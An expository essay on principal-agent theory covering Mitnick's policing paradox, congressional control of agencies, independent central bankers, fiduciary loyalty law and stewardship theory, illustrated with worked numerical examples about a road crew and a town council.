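Attempts to manage deviation can also make it worse. Mitnick (1975), in *The theory of agency*, divided policing into three stages: the diversion of resources from other uses, the operation of a policing mechanism, and the agent's reaction to it. The policing paradox is that watching for visible signs of loyalty can make the agent serve the principal's real goal less well.

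The road crew's timesheets show how this could happen. Suppose the crew has a 40-hour week but loses five hours by going home early. In the other 35 hours it fills 35 holes, each taking an hour, including 15 minutes waiting for the hole to drain. Four in five patches survive the winter, so a week's work produces 28 lasting patches.

The councillors hear about the early finishes and tell the road clerk to check the timesheets. She now spends Fridays at her desk instead of looking at last year's patches. The crew no longer goes home early, but accounting for every quarter of an hour takes four hours a week, which leaves 36 hours for filling holes. If the crew went on working as before, it would produce 28.8 lasting patches a week, slightly more than it used to.

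But 15 minutes spent waiting for a hole to drain looks like idleness on a timesheet, so the crew stops waiting. Each hole now takes 45 minutes, and the crew fills 48 a week instead of 35. Only half of these wet patches survive the winter, which leaves 24. The timesheets have improved, with more holes filled and no missing hours, but the roads have got worse. The council may take another winter or two to notice, because the clerk no longer looks at old patches.

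This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that a bonus for one task draws the agent away from another that nobody measures, except that here checking has the same effect without a bonus. Checking also takes up the clerk's Fridays, even before the crew reacts.

Mitnick himself applied the idea to government regulators. In the 1975 paper, public interest groups, which want regulators to serve the public, do the policing. He argued that these groups often have to check whether regulators appear faithful, because they cannot easily check whether the regulators' decisions are good for the public. He later set out the wider framework in *Regulation and the Theory of Agency* (1982), where he treated regulation as a kind of agency relationship, with the usual difficulties of controlling agents.

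Suppose a group wants fair electricity prices. To judge a price, it would need to know the power company's costs and hire engineers to interpret them, but it can show that a commissioner accepted a free dinner with just the receipt. So the group moves a researcher from the price hearings to the commissioners' diaries, then campaigns successfully for a ban on private meetings with the company. To avoid looking compromised, the commissioners stop talking even to the engineers who could have told them where the company wastes money. The commission now attracts less suspicion, but it knows less and may set a worse price.

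Mitnick added that such groups may sometimes prefer to police appearances. One plausible reason is that a free dinner is easier to explain to donors than a pricing formula. In his history of the subject, Mitnick asked why critics of public agencies concentrate on officials who enrich themselves when the public's real complaint is poor results, and his theory thus offers an answer.

Regulators may also distort their decisions to protect their reputations. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises a model by the economist Clare Leaver in which an evaluator, such as a manager or politician, judges a regulator that oversees a firm. The regulator has a reason to avoid decisions that would make the firm complain, even if those decisions are right and the regulator is neither corrupt nor seeking a bigger budget.

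Mitnick's paper supports a claim about what may happen, but not about how often it happens. The outcome depends on how much harm the visible misconduct was already doing. If commissioners are taking bribes to approve inflated prices, a ban on private meetings could save the public far more than the lost conversations were worth. If the road crew had been going home at noon every day, stricter timesheets would probably have improved the roads, even if the crew filled some holes while they were wet.

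### Why a principal might choose an imperfect agent

In 2024 Pitt Business marked the theory's fiftieth anniversary with three short cases. In one of them, a company's owner is disappointed with its results and orders employees to stop working remotely. The owner can now see that they are at work, but still can't tell whether they are working well. When results remain poor, the owner decides that putting them right would cost more than it would gain, and leaves things alone. The case combines the policing of a visible sign with Alchian's reason for giving up. (In another case, employees work all weekend to restore hacked servers although they could easily leave for a competitor, which depends on a sense of duty and needs a different explanation.)

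A company may also hire adaptable people and train them instead of paying for specialists. This saves money, and Mitnick adds in a later version of his history that an agent who is perfect for today's job may not be perfect for next year's.

Suppose a specialist costs 70 a year and produces 100 in the first year, but only 70 in each of the next two because the technology has changed. An adaptable recruit costs 55 a year, plus 20 for training in the first year, and produces 70 in the first year and 90 in each of the next two. In the first year the company gains 30 from the specialist and loses 5 on the recruit. Over three years it gains 30 from the specialist and 65 from the recruit.

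Mitnick thinks imperfect agents can be the better choice even in the first year. A company already has managers and procedures for directing people, and it may be cheaper to direct one more beginner than to hire an expert who needs no direction. The council, for example, may already employ an engineer who tells the crew which asphalt to use, so it gains little by paying extra for a crew that knows. Mitnick concludes that an organisation is more than the "nexus" of contracts that Jensen and Meckling described, because it can keep changing its instructions after hiring someone.

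This is a good argument for hiring beginners, but a beginner's imperfection is a lack of skill. The company in the case does not want employees who steal or cut corners. The owner who gives up on poor results comes closer to accepting agency slack, but would have preferred good results if they had been cheaper to get. So the cases show that principals often decline to pay for perfect agents, but not that anyone prefers an agent who deviates.

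### Is this just residual loss?

An economist could object that Jensen and Meckling's residual loss already covers all of this. The objection is correct about the arithmetic, since the council in the first example spends 16 on monitoring and bears a residual loss of 20, for total agency costs of 36. Mitnick can point out that he presented and published his argument before Jensen and Meckling published theirs, but that does not show that the two arguments differ.

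His better reply is that a theory of agency has to be more than a theory of incentives. Two principals can bear the same residual loss in very different ways. One council with a loss of 20 might buy insurance, while another spends the crew's fines on its library. The two could look alike in an economist's accounts. If a better crew came along ten years later, the insured council would be glad, but the other would lose the fines and have to close its library on Saturdays.

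Economists can include some of these responses in their models, as Laffont's work on regulation shows. Several later writers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Towards a social theory of agency* (2012) recommends building the institutions around principals and agents into agency models. Pepper, who studies large listed companies in the United States and Britain, thinks the standard theory describes their agency problem correctly and that its conclusions follow from its premises. But he disputes some of those premises and draws on institutional economics and legal scholarship to revise them. Mitnick describes his own theory and Ross's as complementary. The institutional theory seems to be an extension of the economic one, with its own subject matter but no competing explanation of why perfect control does not pay.

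### Does it explain too much?

A more serious objection is that "institutions respond" can explain any outcome. If the council hires an inspector, that counts as managing the deviation, while buying insurance counts as buffering and doing nothing presumably counts as adapting. Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer (2019), in *Uninhibited Institutionalisms*, make a similar complaint about institutional theory in organisation studies, a much larger body of work than Mitnick's. They think it now tries to account for so much that it is hard to say what is distinctive about it.

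Economists face the same difficulty. In his lecture slides *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, Gailmard (2013) asks whether there is any pattern that no principal–agent model can explain. He describes the field as a family of models rather than one overarching theory. The usual defence is that each model states its assumptions, so a reader can check whether they hold and whether the predicted behaviour follows.

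Mitnick's list of four responses is only a way of sorting examples, because his history of the theory does not say when to expect each one. Adding conditions would make the list testable. For example, principals should manage deviation more when monitoring becomes cheaper, and buffer it when limiting the harm is easier than observing the conduct. Distortion should be most likely where an institution receives money or staff because the deviation continues. The policing paradox is already testable, since it describes a sequence of events that an observer could look for and fail to find.

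### What the institutional theory predicts

The two theories differ on how closely a council will monitor its crew's hours. In the economic theory, a council that designs its own contract and foresees the wet holes will check timesheets less closely. Mitnick's argument implies that the close checking may continue, because outside critics often demand it, and they can see timesheets but not the foundations of a road. It also predicts that after a bad winter these critics will call for stricter attendance rules, even if nobody suspects the crew of going home early. The standard economic model has only one principal and one agent, so it leaves out such critics, though an economist could add them.

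The institutional view also differs from the simple model on what happens when monitoring suddenly becomes cheaper. In the simple model, if the price of inspection falls from 4 to 1, the council moves at once from four hours of inspection to nine, and its loss falls from 20 to 10. It should also need less insurance. On the institutional view, the change should be slower and less complete, because the claims office has staff who want to keep their jobs and the library has come to rely on the fines. If institutions generally dropped their old arrangements as soon as these were no longer worthwhile, this part of the theory would be wrong.

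The most precise prediction comes from Mitnick's later work on how people judge what others claim about themselves, for example in a job application. Checking costs money, so people limit it. Under a rule of thumb Mitnick calls the Rule of Two, they want a second independent observation to back up a statement but do not necessarily ask for a third.

Stopping at two checks is often sensible. Suppose false claims by job applicants would cost the council 100 if nobody checked them. Each check costs 4 and lets one false claim in five through. The loss from false claims falls to 20 after one check, 4 after two and 0.8 after three. The second check saves 16, but the third would save only 3.2, which is less than it costs, so the council should stop at two.

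For a more important job, where false claims would cost 1,000, the third check saves 32 and the fourth saves 6.4, so the council should make four. A council that weighs costs this way will check a chief engineer's claims twice as often as a road sweeper's, while one that follows the Rule of Two will ask for two references in both cases.

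## The political view: control comes from procedures, complaints and selection

The town council can refuse to pay a road crew whose patches fail, but a legislature can't control an environmental agency this way. The agency's staff earn fixed salaries, nobody can work out a sensible bonus for clean air, and the legislators disagree about how clean the air should be. Political scientists who study such agencies therefore say little about pay and look instead at how legislators choose officials, write their procedures and hear about bad decisions.

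### Four tools

Kiewiet and McCubbins, in their 1991 book on delegation by the US Congress, sorted controls into four kinds. Before the work starts, the principal can screen candidates and design the contract, which for an agency is mostly the law that gives it its powers. Once the work begins, the principal can monitor the agent and demand reports, or give another body the power to block the agent's actions. According to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of student notes on the book, the two men conceded that Congress cannot monitor agencies adequately after the event. Their case for control therefore relies heavily on choices Congress makes beforehand.

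Their example of screening is how members of Congress choose party leaders, who tend to come from the ideological middle of each party. Members can watch a leader less closely if the leader already wants roughly what the typical member wants.

Kiewiet and McCubbins's account of the federal budget shows how much the design of an agent's job can matter. In 1921 Congress gave the president sole authority to propose each year's budget and created the Bureau of the Budget to help. Kiewiet and McCubbins argued that this suited the Republican majority, which wanted to cut spending, because a central office could trim requests from departments full of Democratic appointees whom civil service rules protected. Many scholars instead regard the change as a surrender of power.

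### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to monitor an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble on their own initiative. The usual methods include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2020). With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and then wait for complaints.

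Congress conducts few patrols because it rationally prefers alarms, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*. Many scholars had instead concluded that it neglects oversight because policy is too complex or its committees are too weak. Legislators often write vague laws, so they may not know that an agency has broken one until somebody complains. McCubbins adds in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators can claim electoral credit for fixing a problem that voters have complained about, whereas a patrol may turn up problems that no voter cares about.

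Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a year and legislators would dislike 10 of them. A committee that examines 20 decisions at random will find two of the bad ones on average. If six of the ten hurt organised groups that complain, the committee hears about those six without examining any decisions. It doesn't hear about the other four, because the people they hurt don't know what the agency did or whom to call. McCubbins accepts that some groups stay silent, but observes that this does legislators little harm because such groups rarely influence elections. Relying on complaints, or "fire alarms", may therefore serve legislators much better than it serves the public.

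Complaints can also be false. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, compared the legislator's three sources of information. Inspecting the agency directly takes the time that delegation was supposed to save. The agency's reports come from people who know the facts but may not want to share them, and outside groups have interests of their own. Legislators can still learn from a group that sometimes lies if they know something about its motives.

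For example, suppose one new rule in five is bad from the legislators' point of view. If a trade association objects to every rule, legislators learn nothing from its objections, and the chance that any given rule is bad is still one in five. But suppose false complaints harm the association, perhaps because committees punish false testimony, so it objects to all the bad rules and only a quarter of the good ones. Out of 100 rules, it objects to 20 bad ones and 20 good ones, so a rule it objects to has a one in two chance of being bad. Lupia and McCubbins concluded that Congress has many ways to create conditions in which it can learn from others, and so can manage agencies that know much more than it does.

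### Slack that everyone can see

Good information is of little use to legislators who cannot agree on what to do with it. Suppose the strictness of a pollution rule runs from 0 to 4. The House of Representatives wants 0, the Senate wants 3, and they have compromised on a law that sets 1. The agency wants 4. Everyone knows all of this and can see exactly what the agency does, but overruling it takes a new law that both chambers support.

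If the agency adopts a rule of 3, the House will want to relax it, but the Senate will refuse because 3 is its favourite policy. If the agency adopts 4, both chambers will want a lower number and could pass a law between 2 and 3, leaving the agency no better off than at 3. So the agency chooses 3 and gets most of what it wants without hiding anything. If the Senate wanted 1.5, the agency could get only 1.5, because both chambers would agree to undo anything stricter.

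The agency's freedom therefore depends on how far apart its overseers are, and on who has to agree before they can act.

| House wants | Senate wants | Who can stop the agency | Strictest rule that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Both chambers together | 3 |
| 0 | 1.5 | Both chambers together | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | Both chambers and a president who wants 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 3 | Either chamber alone | 1 |

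The third row leaves out Congress's power to override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote. According to McCubbins, an agency can avoid being overruled by pleasing just one chamber or the president.

The last row resembles the legislative veto, a provision in some laws that let one chamber of Congress strike down an agency's decision. With that power, the House would reject anything stricter than 1, so the agency would have to keep to the original compromise. The Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, but McCubbins reports that Congress kept using them.

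This is slack even though the Senate likes the result, because the two chambers agreed on 1 and the agency has given the Senate a policy that it could not win by bargaining. The model omits some ways the House could respond. A court might hold the agency to the law, or the House might refuse to approve money for enforcement, though the Senate could then hold up spending that the House wants. A House that foresaw this would hesitate to vote for the law unless it also included some protection against the agency.

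### Control built in beforehand

McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that administrative procedures can provide this protection. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency must announce that it is considering a new policy, invite comments, and connect its decision to the evidence. These duties seem meant to be fair to the people affected, but McCubbins points out that they also help politicians. An agency that must give notice cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters. The comments show which groups care about the decision, and the delay gives legislators time to object.

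Legislators can also "stack the deck" by writing procedures that favour the groups they want to win. McCubbins thinks the burden of proof may be their most important tool for this. Suppose tests show that 30 of 100 new chemicals are safe and 10 are harmful, and leave the other 60 uncertain. If manufacturers have to prove safety, 30 chemicals reach the market, but if the agency has to prove harm, 90 do. The agency has the same staff and evidence in both cases, and nobody has to supervise it to get the intended result.

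Congress has used both rules. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and McCubbins observed in 1999 that few new drugs reached the American market compared with other countries. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that a chemical was hazardous. According to McCubbins, the EPA had been unable to regulate any of about 50,000 chemicals under that law, apart from those that posed an imminent risk. (Congress tightened the law in 2016.)

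His nuclear example is less convincing. In 1969 Congress required federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of their projects, and in 1971 a court applied this to nuclear plants. Environmental groups could then intervene early and sue, and nobody ordered a new nuclear plant between 1978 and 1985. But demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than power companies had expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public, so it is hard to tell how many plants the new procedure stopped.

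Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, provides a closer test. Congress changed how the programme paid physicians, intending some to gain at the expense of others. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comments that physicians sent to the responsible agency, and found that the agency was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the procedure had favoured the intended winners. Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, but an open procedure also lets the losers comment, and they may have more reason to do so.

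In a 1995 article summarised by Wikisum, the political scientist Kathleen Bawn describes a trade-off between knowing what an agency will do and getting the technically best rule. A legislature that dictates every step of an agency's procedures can predict the result, but it wastes some of the expertise it set up the agency to provide.

### Opponents help to design the agency

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought procedures could keep agencies mirroring the political forces that produced a law "long after the coalition behind the legislation has disbanded" (quoted in Laffont and Tirole 1989, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*). The political scientist Terry Moe agreed that political winners try to use procedures to protect their policies, but he thought this made agencies worse.

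In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Moe argued that the winners of a legislative battle know they may lose the next election, and that their opponents could then use an agency's wide discretion for their own ends. Suppose a flexible agency is worth 10 a year to its supporters while their side is in office and nothing when the other side is. A rigid agency, bound by detailed rules and deadlines, is worth 6 a year whoever is in office. The supporters will choose the rigid agency if they expect to be out of office more than 40 per cent of the time, even though it is worth less to them than a flexible one while they are in office.

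A bill's opponents make matters worse. In the American system, supporters usually need some of their votes, and in return the opponents demand cumbersome procedures, split responsibilities and many chances to appeal, because they want the agency to achieve less. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, for example, it gave appeals to a separate commission. This was a compromise with Republicans who did not want the Labor Department to make the rules, enforce them and also judge the disputes.

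Moe's argument implies that some of an agency's failures may exist because somebody bargained for them, which undermines the economists' idea that the remaining deviation is simply what would cost too much to remove. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe traces the economists' mistake to theories that treat political institutions as voluntary agreements. A road crew that dislikes the council's terms can look for other work, but citizens who lose a vote must live under the agency the winners create unless they leave the country. The winners could in theory compensate them, but Moe thinks such bargains are usually too hard to arrange and enforce.

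Sabotage can be hard to tell from ordinary deck-stacking. McCubbins describes how Congress set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission so that outside groups wrote its safety rules. Funding a rule would have taken more money than the commission had for the whole approval process, so only groups willing to bear the expense took part. McCubbins treats this as a way of giving power to the groups most interested in product safety, but it could also have been a concession to win opponents' votes. Deciding between these explanations would require finding out who asked for the procedure, since its awkwardness is consistent with both.

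### Why a principal may want an agent who disagrees

The ideal agent does not always want what its principal wants, as the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985. A government would like people to expect low inflation, because they will then accept modest wage rises. Once they have, it is tempted to let prices rise faster than they expected, which makes labour cheaper and raises employment. But people foresee this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. Laffont and Tirole note that a legal limit on the growth of the money supply may help even if the monetary authorities are entirely benevolent.

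Rogoff's remedy was to appoint a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose the public's yearly loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and a target 1 point above its normal level. Unexpected inflation raises employment point for point, and random shocks move employment up or down with a variance of 4. The banker sees each shock before acting and can soften its effect. The public gives employment a weight of 1, and the question is what weight the banker should give it.

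| Banker's weight on employment | Loss from expected inflation | Loss from bad and good luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

(The public also loses 1 in every row because average employment stays at its normal level.) A banker who shares the public's wishes produces an inflation rate of 1 without raising average employment. One who cares half as much about employment does better. A banker who cares only about inflation does the worst of the three, because he does nothing to help in a slump. Rogoff likewise recommended a banker who gives inflation more weight than the public does, but not unlimited weight.

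The banker also has to be hard to dismiss, because the government benefits from an agent who will refuse its future requests. If a minister could replace her whenever unemployment rose, wage negotiators would pay attention to the minister's wishes and ignore hers.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, made this a general distinction in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). When governments delegate to save time or use expertise, they want an agent who shares their preferences and whom they can control. They also delegate to make a promise believable, which requires what Majone called a trustee, with different preferences and secure authority, such as an independent central bank. By the strict test that Hawkins and colleagues use, an institution is hardly an agent if governments cannot take back its authority. The drawback is that governments also cannot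 easily correct a trustee when it is wrong.

Bias can also be useful because it makes officials work harder. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that public officials are especially difficult to monitor, so agencies tend to hire people who are biased against those they deal with. An officer who dislikes suspects may pursue them energetically even when nobody is watching. He may also treat them unfairly, which is a different kind of deviation from what the agency wants.

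### Does Congress control its agencies?

The most famous dispute about political control concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. In the 1970s it tried to restrict television advertising to children and brought antitrust suits against the largest oil and cereal companies. In 1979 Congress held angry hearings, and over the next two years it stopped several of these projects. Many observers concluded that the agency had been out of control until Congress started paying attention.

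Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, argued instead that the FTC had followed the wishes of its Senate subcommittee for years, and that those wishes had then changed. As they explain in a shorter account, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six after the 1976 election, and only two of the six had served on it before. They measured members' support for consumer protection using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

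Weingast and Moran then compared the ratings with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a new law on honest lending and a smaller share under older laws that protected small businesses or governed the labelling of wool and fur. On this account, nobody had to order these changes because officials knew that Congress could cut their budget or hold hostile hearings, a threat that Weingast called "the big club behind the door".

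The statistical evidence that the FTC obeyed Congress stops in 1976, just before the subcommittee changed. The agency then did not adjust quickly enough to avoid the hearings. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to the many cases already in progress, and perhaps to a stubborn new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had worked for the old committee and written much of its legislation. That is plausible, but it means the silent threat failed on the one occasion when Congress changed direction sharply.

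In his 1987 reply, Moe thought Weingast and Moran had left out the president, according to Wikisum's *Moe*. Politicians had long used the FTC to give jobs to their friends. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the idle staff and turned the agency towards consumer protection. Many members of Congress resisted because they would have fewer jobs to hand out. If the subcommittee grew more liberal in the same years, its ratings would rise along with the FTC's consumer cases even if Nixon's chairmen had caused the increase in cases.

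Moe also doubted that Congress had much power to punish agencies. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly would weaken enforcement further, new legislation is hard to pass, and the president appoints the agency's leaders. Moe criticized the statistics too, and Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* says that the original analysis had serious problems and that its authors redid it with Randall Calvert in 1986. Moe seems right that the study does not show control by Congress in particular, but it does suggest that the FTC responded to somebody in elected office.

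Part of the difficulty is that hearings can be absent under full control or no control. Congress has nothing to hold hearings about if agencies fear it so much that they never stray, and it also holds none if it pays no attention. Suppose Congress responds with a hearing to a share *h* of an agency's deviations, and the agency strays in a share 1 − *h* of its decisions. Out of 100 decisions, there will be 100·*h*·(1 − *h*) hearings. This number is zero when *h* is 0 or 1, and highest, at 25, when *h* is one half. A rise in hearings could therefore mean that control is getting stronger or weaker, depending on where it started.

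Later research has questioned whether oversight is rare. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. This effect is better evidence of influence than the number of hearings, but it also implies that the agencies were doing something Congress disliked before the hearings.

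Even an agency that obeys its committee may not be serving Congress as a whole. Weingast and Moran themselves thought committees were often unrepresentative and protected agencies for the benefit of their own constituents. McCubbins replies that the spending committees keep the others in check. Moe still has a fair question about whose wishes the agency is supposed to follow, since no one can measure control without first answering it.

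Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 wanting lighter regulation. He appointed Anne Gorsuch, who shared his aim, to run the EPA, and the agency's budget fell. B. Dan Wood's 1988 study, *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, found that the president still had limited influence over enforcement of the clean air laws, and that enforcement could even move in the opposite direction from the one he wanted. Wood attributed this to the EPA's considerable resources and its zeal in using them.

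When the EPA's staff resisted Reagan, they were enforcing a law that Congress had passed and had not repealed. The Democrats controlled the House throughout his presidency, so he could not weaken the law without some of their votes. As in the two-chamber model, officials who disappointed one principal could count on another to protect them.

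## The view from duty: loyalty and norms do what contracts cannot

The EPA's staff enforced the clean air laws against Reagan's wishes, though they earned no bonus for it. Writers who emphasize duty think that agents usually do what the job requires because they believe they owe it to someone, and that contracts and inspectors deal with the minority who do not.

A nurse on a night shift has to turn a patient every two hours to prevent bedsores, but she could stay in her chair and write in the chart that she had done it. The patient is asleep, the family has gone home, and a bedsore might have appeared even with regular turning. In economists' simplest model, she stays in her chair because she earns a fixed wage, dislikes effort and has no fear of discovery. Hospitals could hardly function if most nurses behaved this way.

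A hospital could pay a supervisor to check on a night nurse, but the supervisor also works with nobody watching. A second supervisor would raise the same problem. Eventually the hospital has to rely on someone who does the job unwatched, or the threat of punishment is empty. Economists can reply that nurses might report on supervisors too, and that people with careers to protect behave well even when nobody is checking today. Good conduct alone doesn't show why someone behaved well, so anyone arguing from duty needs to explain when people feel a duty and show that the feeling changes what they do.

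### The fiduciary norm

Mitnick's explanation starts with the fiduciary norm, the social expectation that someone acting for a dependent person puts that person's interests first. Mitnick regards it as a social norm, like keeping promises or returning favours, as well as a principle of law. In the case from Pitt Business, the employees who restored the hacked servers had already vested their stock options, so the company had little hold over them. But they knew the company depended desperately on their work and felt they had no real choice but to stay.

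Kenneth Arrow had made a related point about doctors in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Patients cannot judge the treatment they are buying, so people expect a doctor, unlike a salesman, to care about the patient's welfare. In the same year the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Louise Daniels published an experiment, *Responsibility and Dependency*, in which students made paper boxes for a supervisor. Students worked harder if they believed that the supervisor's chance of a prize depended on their output, even when the supervisor would not soon learn how much they had made. This is fairly direct evidence for the norm, though the students gave up very little by making boxes for a short time.

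The norm saves the principal money on control. In the earlier inspection example, with a stake of 100 and inspection at 4 an hour, the council's total cost was 36. Suppose the crew feels responsible for the town's drivers and would do only a quarter of the damage if left alone. The stake falls to 25, the council needs only an hour and a half of inspection, and its total cost falls to 16. If the stake fell to 4, the council should not inspect at all. Mitnick meant this kind of saving when he wrote that such norms economise on agency costs.

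Pitt Business goes further, claiming that the norm improves agents "at no cost to the principal". That claim overlooks the risk of trusting the wrong crew. If the council buys only an hour and a half of inspection and the crew feels no responsibility, bad patches cost 40 a week and the total cost is 46, which is 10 more than if the council had trusted nobody.

The norm is probably also weak where the agent cannot see who depends on him. A road crew working in October cannot know which driver will break an axle in February, and a council with its own lawyers does not look helpless. Even a strong sense of duty can lead an agent to work against the principal's goal. Mitnick's 2000 paper *Moral Tethers* analysed the conflict between serving the principal as a person and serving that goal. An assistant who hides bad sales figures to spare her manager's feelings is loyal to him, but he will order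 too much stock as a result.

### An open-ended duty of loyalty

Courts enforce part of this expectation as a legal duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Under section 8.01, the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit "in all matters connected with the agency relationship", and the next four sections set out more specific duties.

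| Section | What the agent must not do | How the foreman could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Take a material benefit from a third party through the position | Accepts a holiday from the council's asphalt supplier |
| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as, or for, the other side | Sells the council gravel from his own quarry |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal, or help its competitors, while still its agent | Helps a private firm outbid the council's road department for work in the next town |
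| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for his own or others' purposes | Paves a neighbour's drive with the council's roller |

The council can consent to any of these, but under section 8.06 its consent counts only if the foreman has acted in good faith, dealt fairly and told it the material facts. Without that consent, he is liable for accepting the supplier's holiday even if the asphalt was the best and cheapest available. The principal does not have to show harm, as DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*.

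The general duty matters most where the instructions are incomplete. Filling the hole above the collapsed culvert and driving away would satisfy the wording of the council's contract. But according to *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), an agent must interpret instructions as he reasonably believes the principal would want at the time he acts. He must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to his work. The foreman should therefore telephone the council about the culvert, and probably close the road while he waits for an answer. If nobody answers, the duty does not determine how much of the month's budget he should spend.

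This law covers far fewer relationships than the social scientists' theories do, because a legal agent must be under the principal's control. Customers of the travel site Priceline once sued it for secretly keeping the difference between what they had bid for a hotel room and what the room cost. An agent who did this would plainly be in breach, but the courts did not regard Priceline as the customers' agent because they had no control over how it found the room, so they lost. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers whether this law could cover AI agents.

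### Deterrence or commitment

Lawyers disagree about what the duty of loyalty is for. *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1993) argues that fiduciary duties "have no moral footing" and are much like any other contract terms. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) develops this into a theory of deterrence. The agent can act freely at the time, but the principal can later ask a court whether the agent acted in the principal's interests. The court in effect completes the contract by asking what the two sides would have agreed if they had thought of the situation.

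Sitkoff's theory explains why a disloyal agent may have to give up his profit as well as pay for the damage. Suppose the foreman could make 50 from a secret deal that costs the council 30. If he only had to compensate the council, he would still be 20 ahead. If he must hand over the whole 50, he gains nothing from secrecy and does better to tell the council about the deal and ask for a share. But this works only if the council always finds out. If it discovers half of such deals, he keeps 25 on average, and a court would have to take at least 100 each time he is caught to remove the temptation. Sitkoff notes that American law now allows punitive damages for serious breaches, which is a step toward such penalties.

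If loyalty were an ordinary contract term, the parties should be free to drop it. Easterbrook and Fischel claimed that trust law lets them, but Sitkoff says this is simply wrong. In 2002, for example, Delaware's Supreme Court reviewed the decisions of a family's trustees although the trust document said no court could. Sitkoff explains the restriction by arguing that few well-informed people would give up this protection, and that outsiders need to know what a trust is. This explanation preserves the economic theory, but only by letting the law overrule some bargains.

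On the rival reading, loyalty is a commitment that an agent can fail to keep by reasoning badly as well as by acting badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provisionally defines loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for itself, where persisting may require sacrifice. In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, Galoob and Leib (2018) argue that the legal duty of loyalty depends partly on how the agent deliberates, and that a flimsy commitment breaches it. Their later article, *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, rejects the objection that people who work for money cannot have the right motives.

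Their opening case concerns Fassihi, a director of a British software distributor. In 1998 he urged his managing director to bargain hard with their main supplier, while secretly urging the supplier to leave and give its business to a company of his own. The talks collapsed. Bargaining hard may well have been good advice, so if he was disloyal in giving it, the disloyalty must lie in his motive. The English Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2004, but on the ground that he had not told the company what he was doing. Both readings can explain that ruling, since secrecy is a sign of bad faith and also what a deterrent should punish.

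Judges' language is also inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Fiduciary Loyalty Really Loyalty?* (2024) reports a comparison of judicial opinions with online news, which found that "loyalty" usually means different things in the two. That favours Easterbrook and Fischel, but the judges mostly used words describing how sincere and thorough an agent's commitment was, which favours Galoob and Leib. Deterrence seems to explain better what courts do, because courts can take away profits but cannot inspect motives, though it poorly explains why the foreman stays honest about deals the council would never discover.

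### Stewards and agents

*Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) describes such people as stewards, managers who get more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving themselves. They identify with the organisation, care more about achievement and growth than pay, and work best with plenty of discretion. A manager is more likely to act as a steward where superiors involve staff in decisions than where they rely on controls.

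Agency theorists therefore usually want a company's board to have an independent chairman who watches the chief executive, whereas stewardship theorists would let the chief executive chair the board as well. The evidence supports neither side. *Meta-analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton and colleagues, 1998) combined 31 studies of board leadership and found almost no connection between whether the chief executive chaired the board and how well the company did.

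Davis and his co-authors also considered what happens when the two sides expect different things. A steward feels frustrated and betrayed when his principal controls him like a self-interested agent, and he may leave or stop trying. A principal who trusts a self-interested agent loses money to him. Some invented figures illustrate how much the council stands to gain or lose.

| | Crew of stewards | Self-interested crew |
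|---|---|---|
| Council trusts the crew | 10 | 0 |
| Council controls the crew | 6 | 5 |

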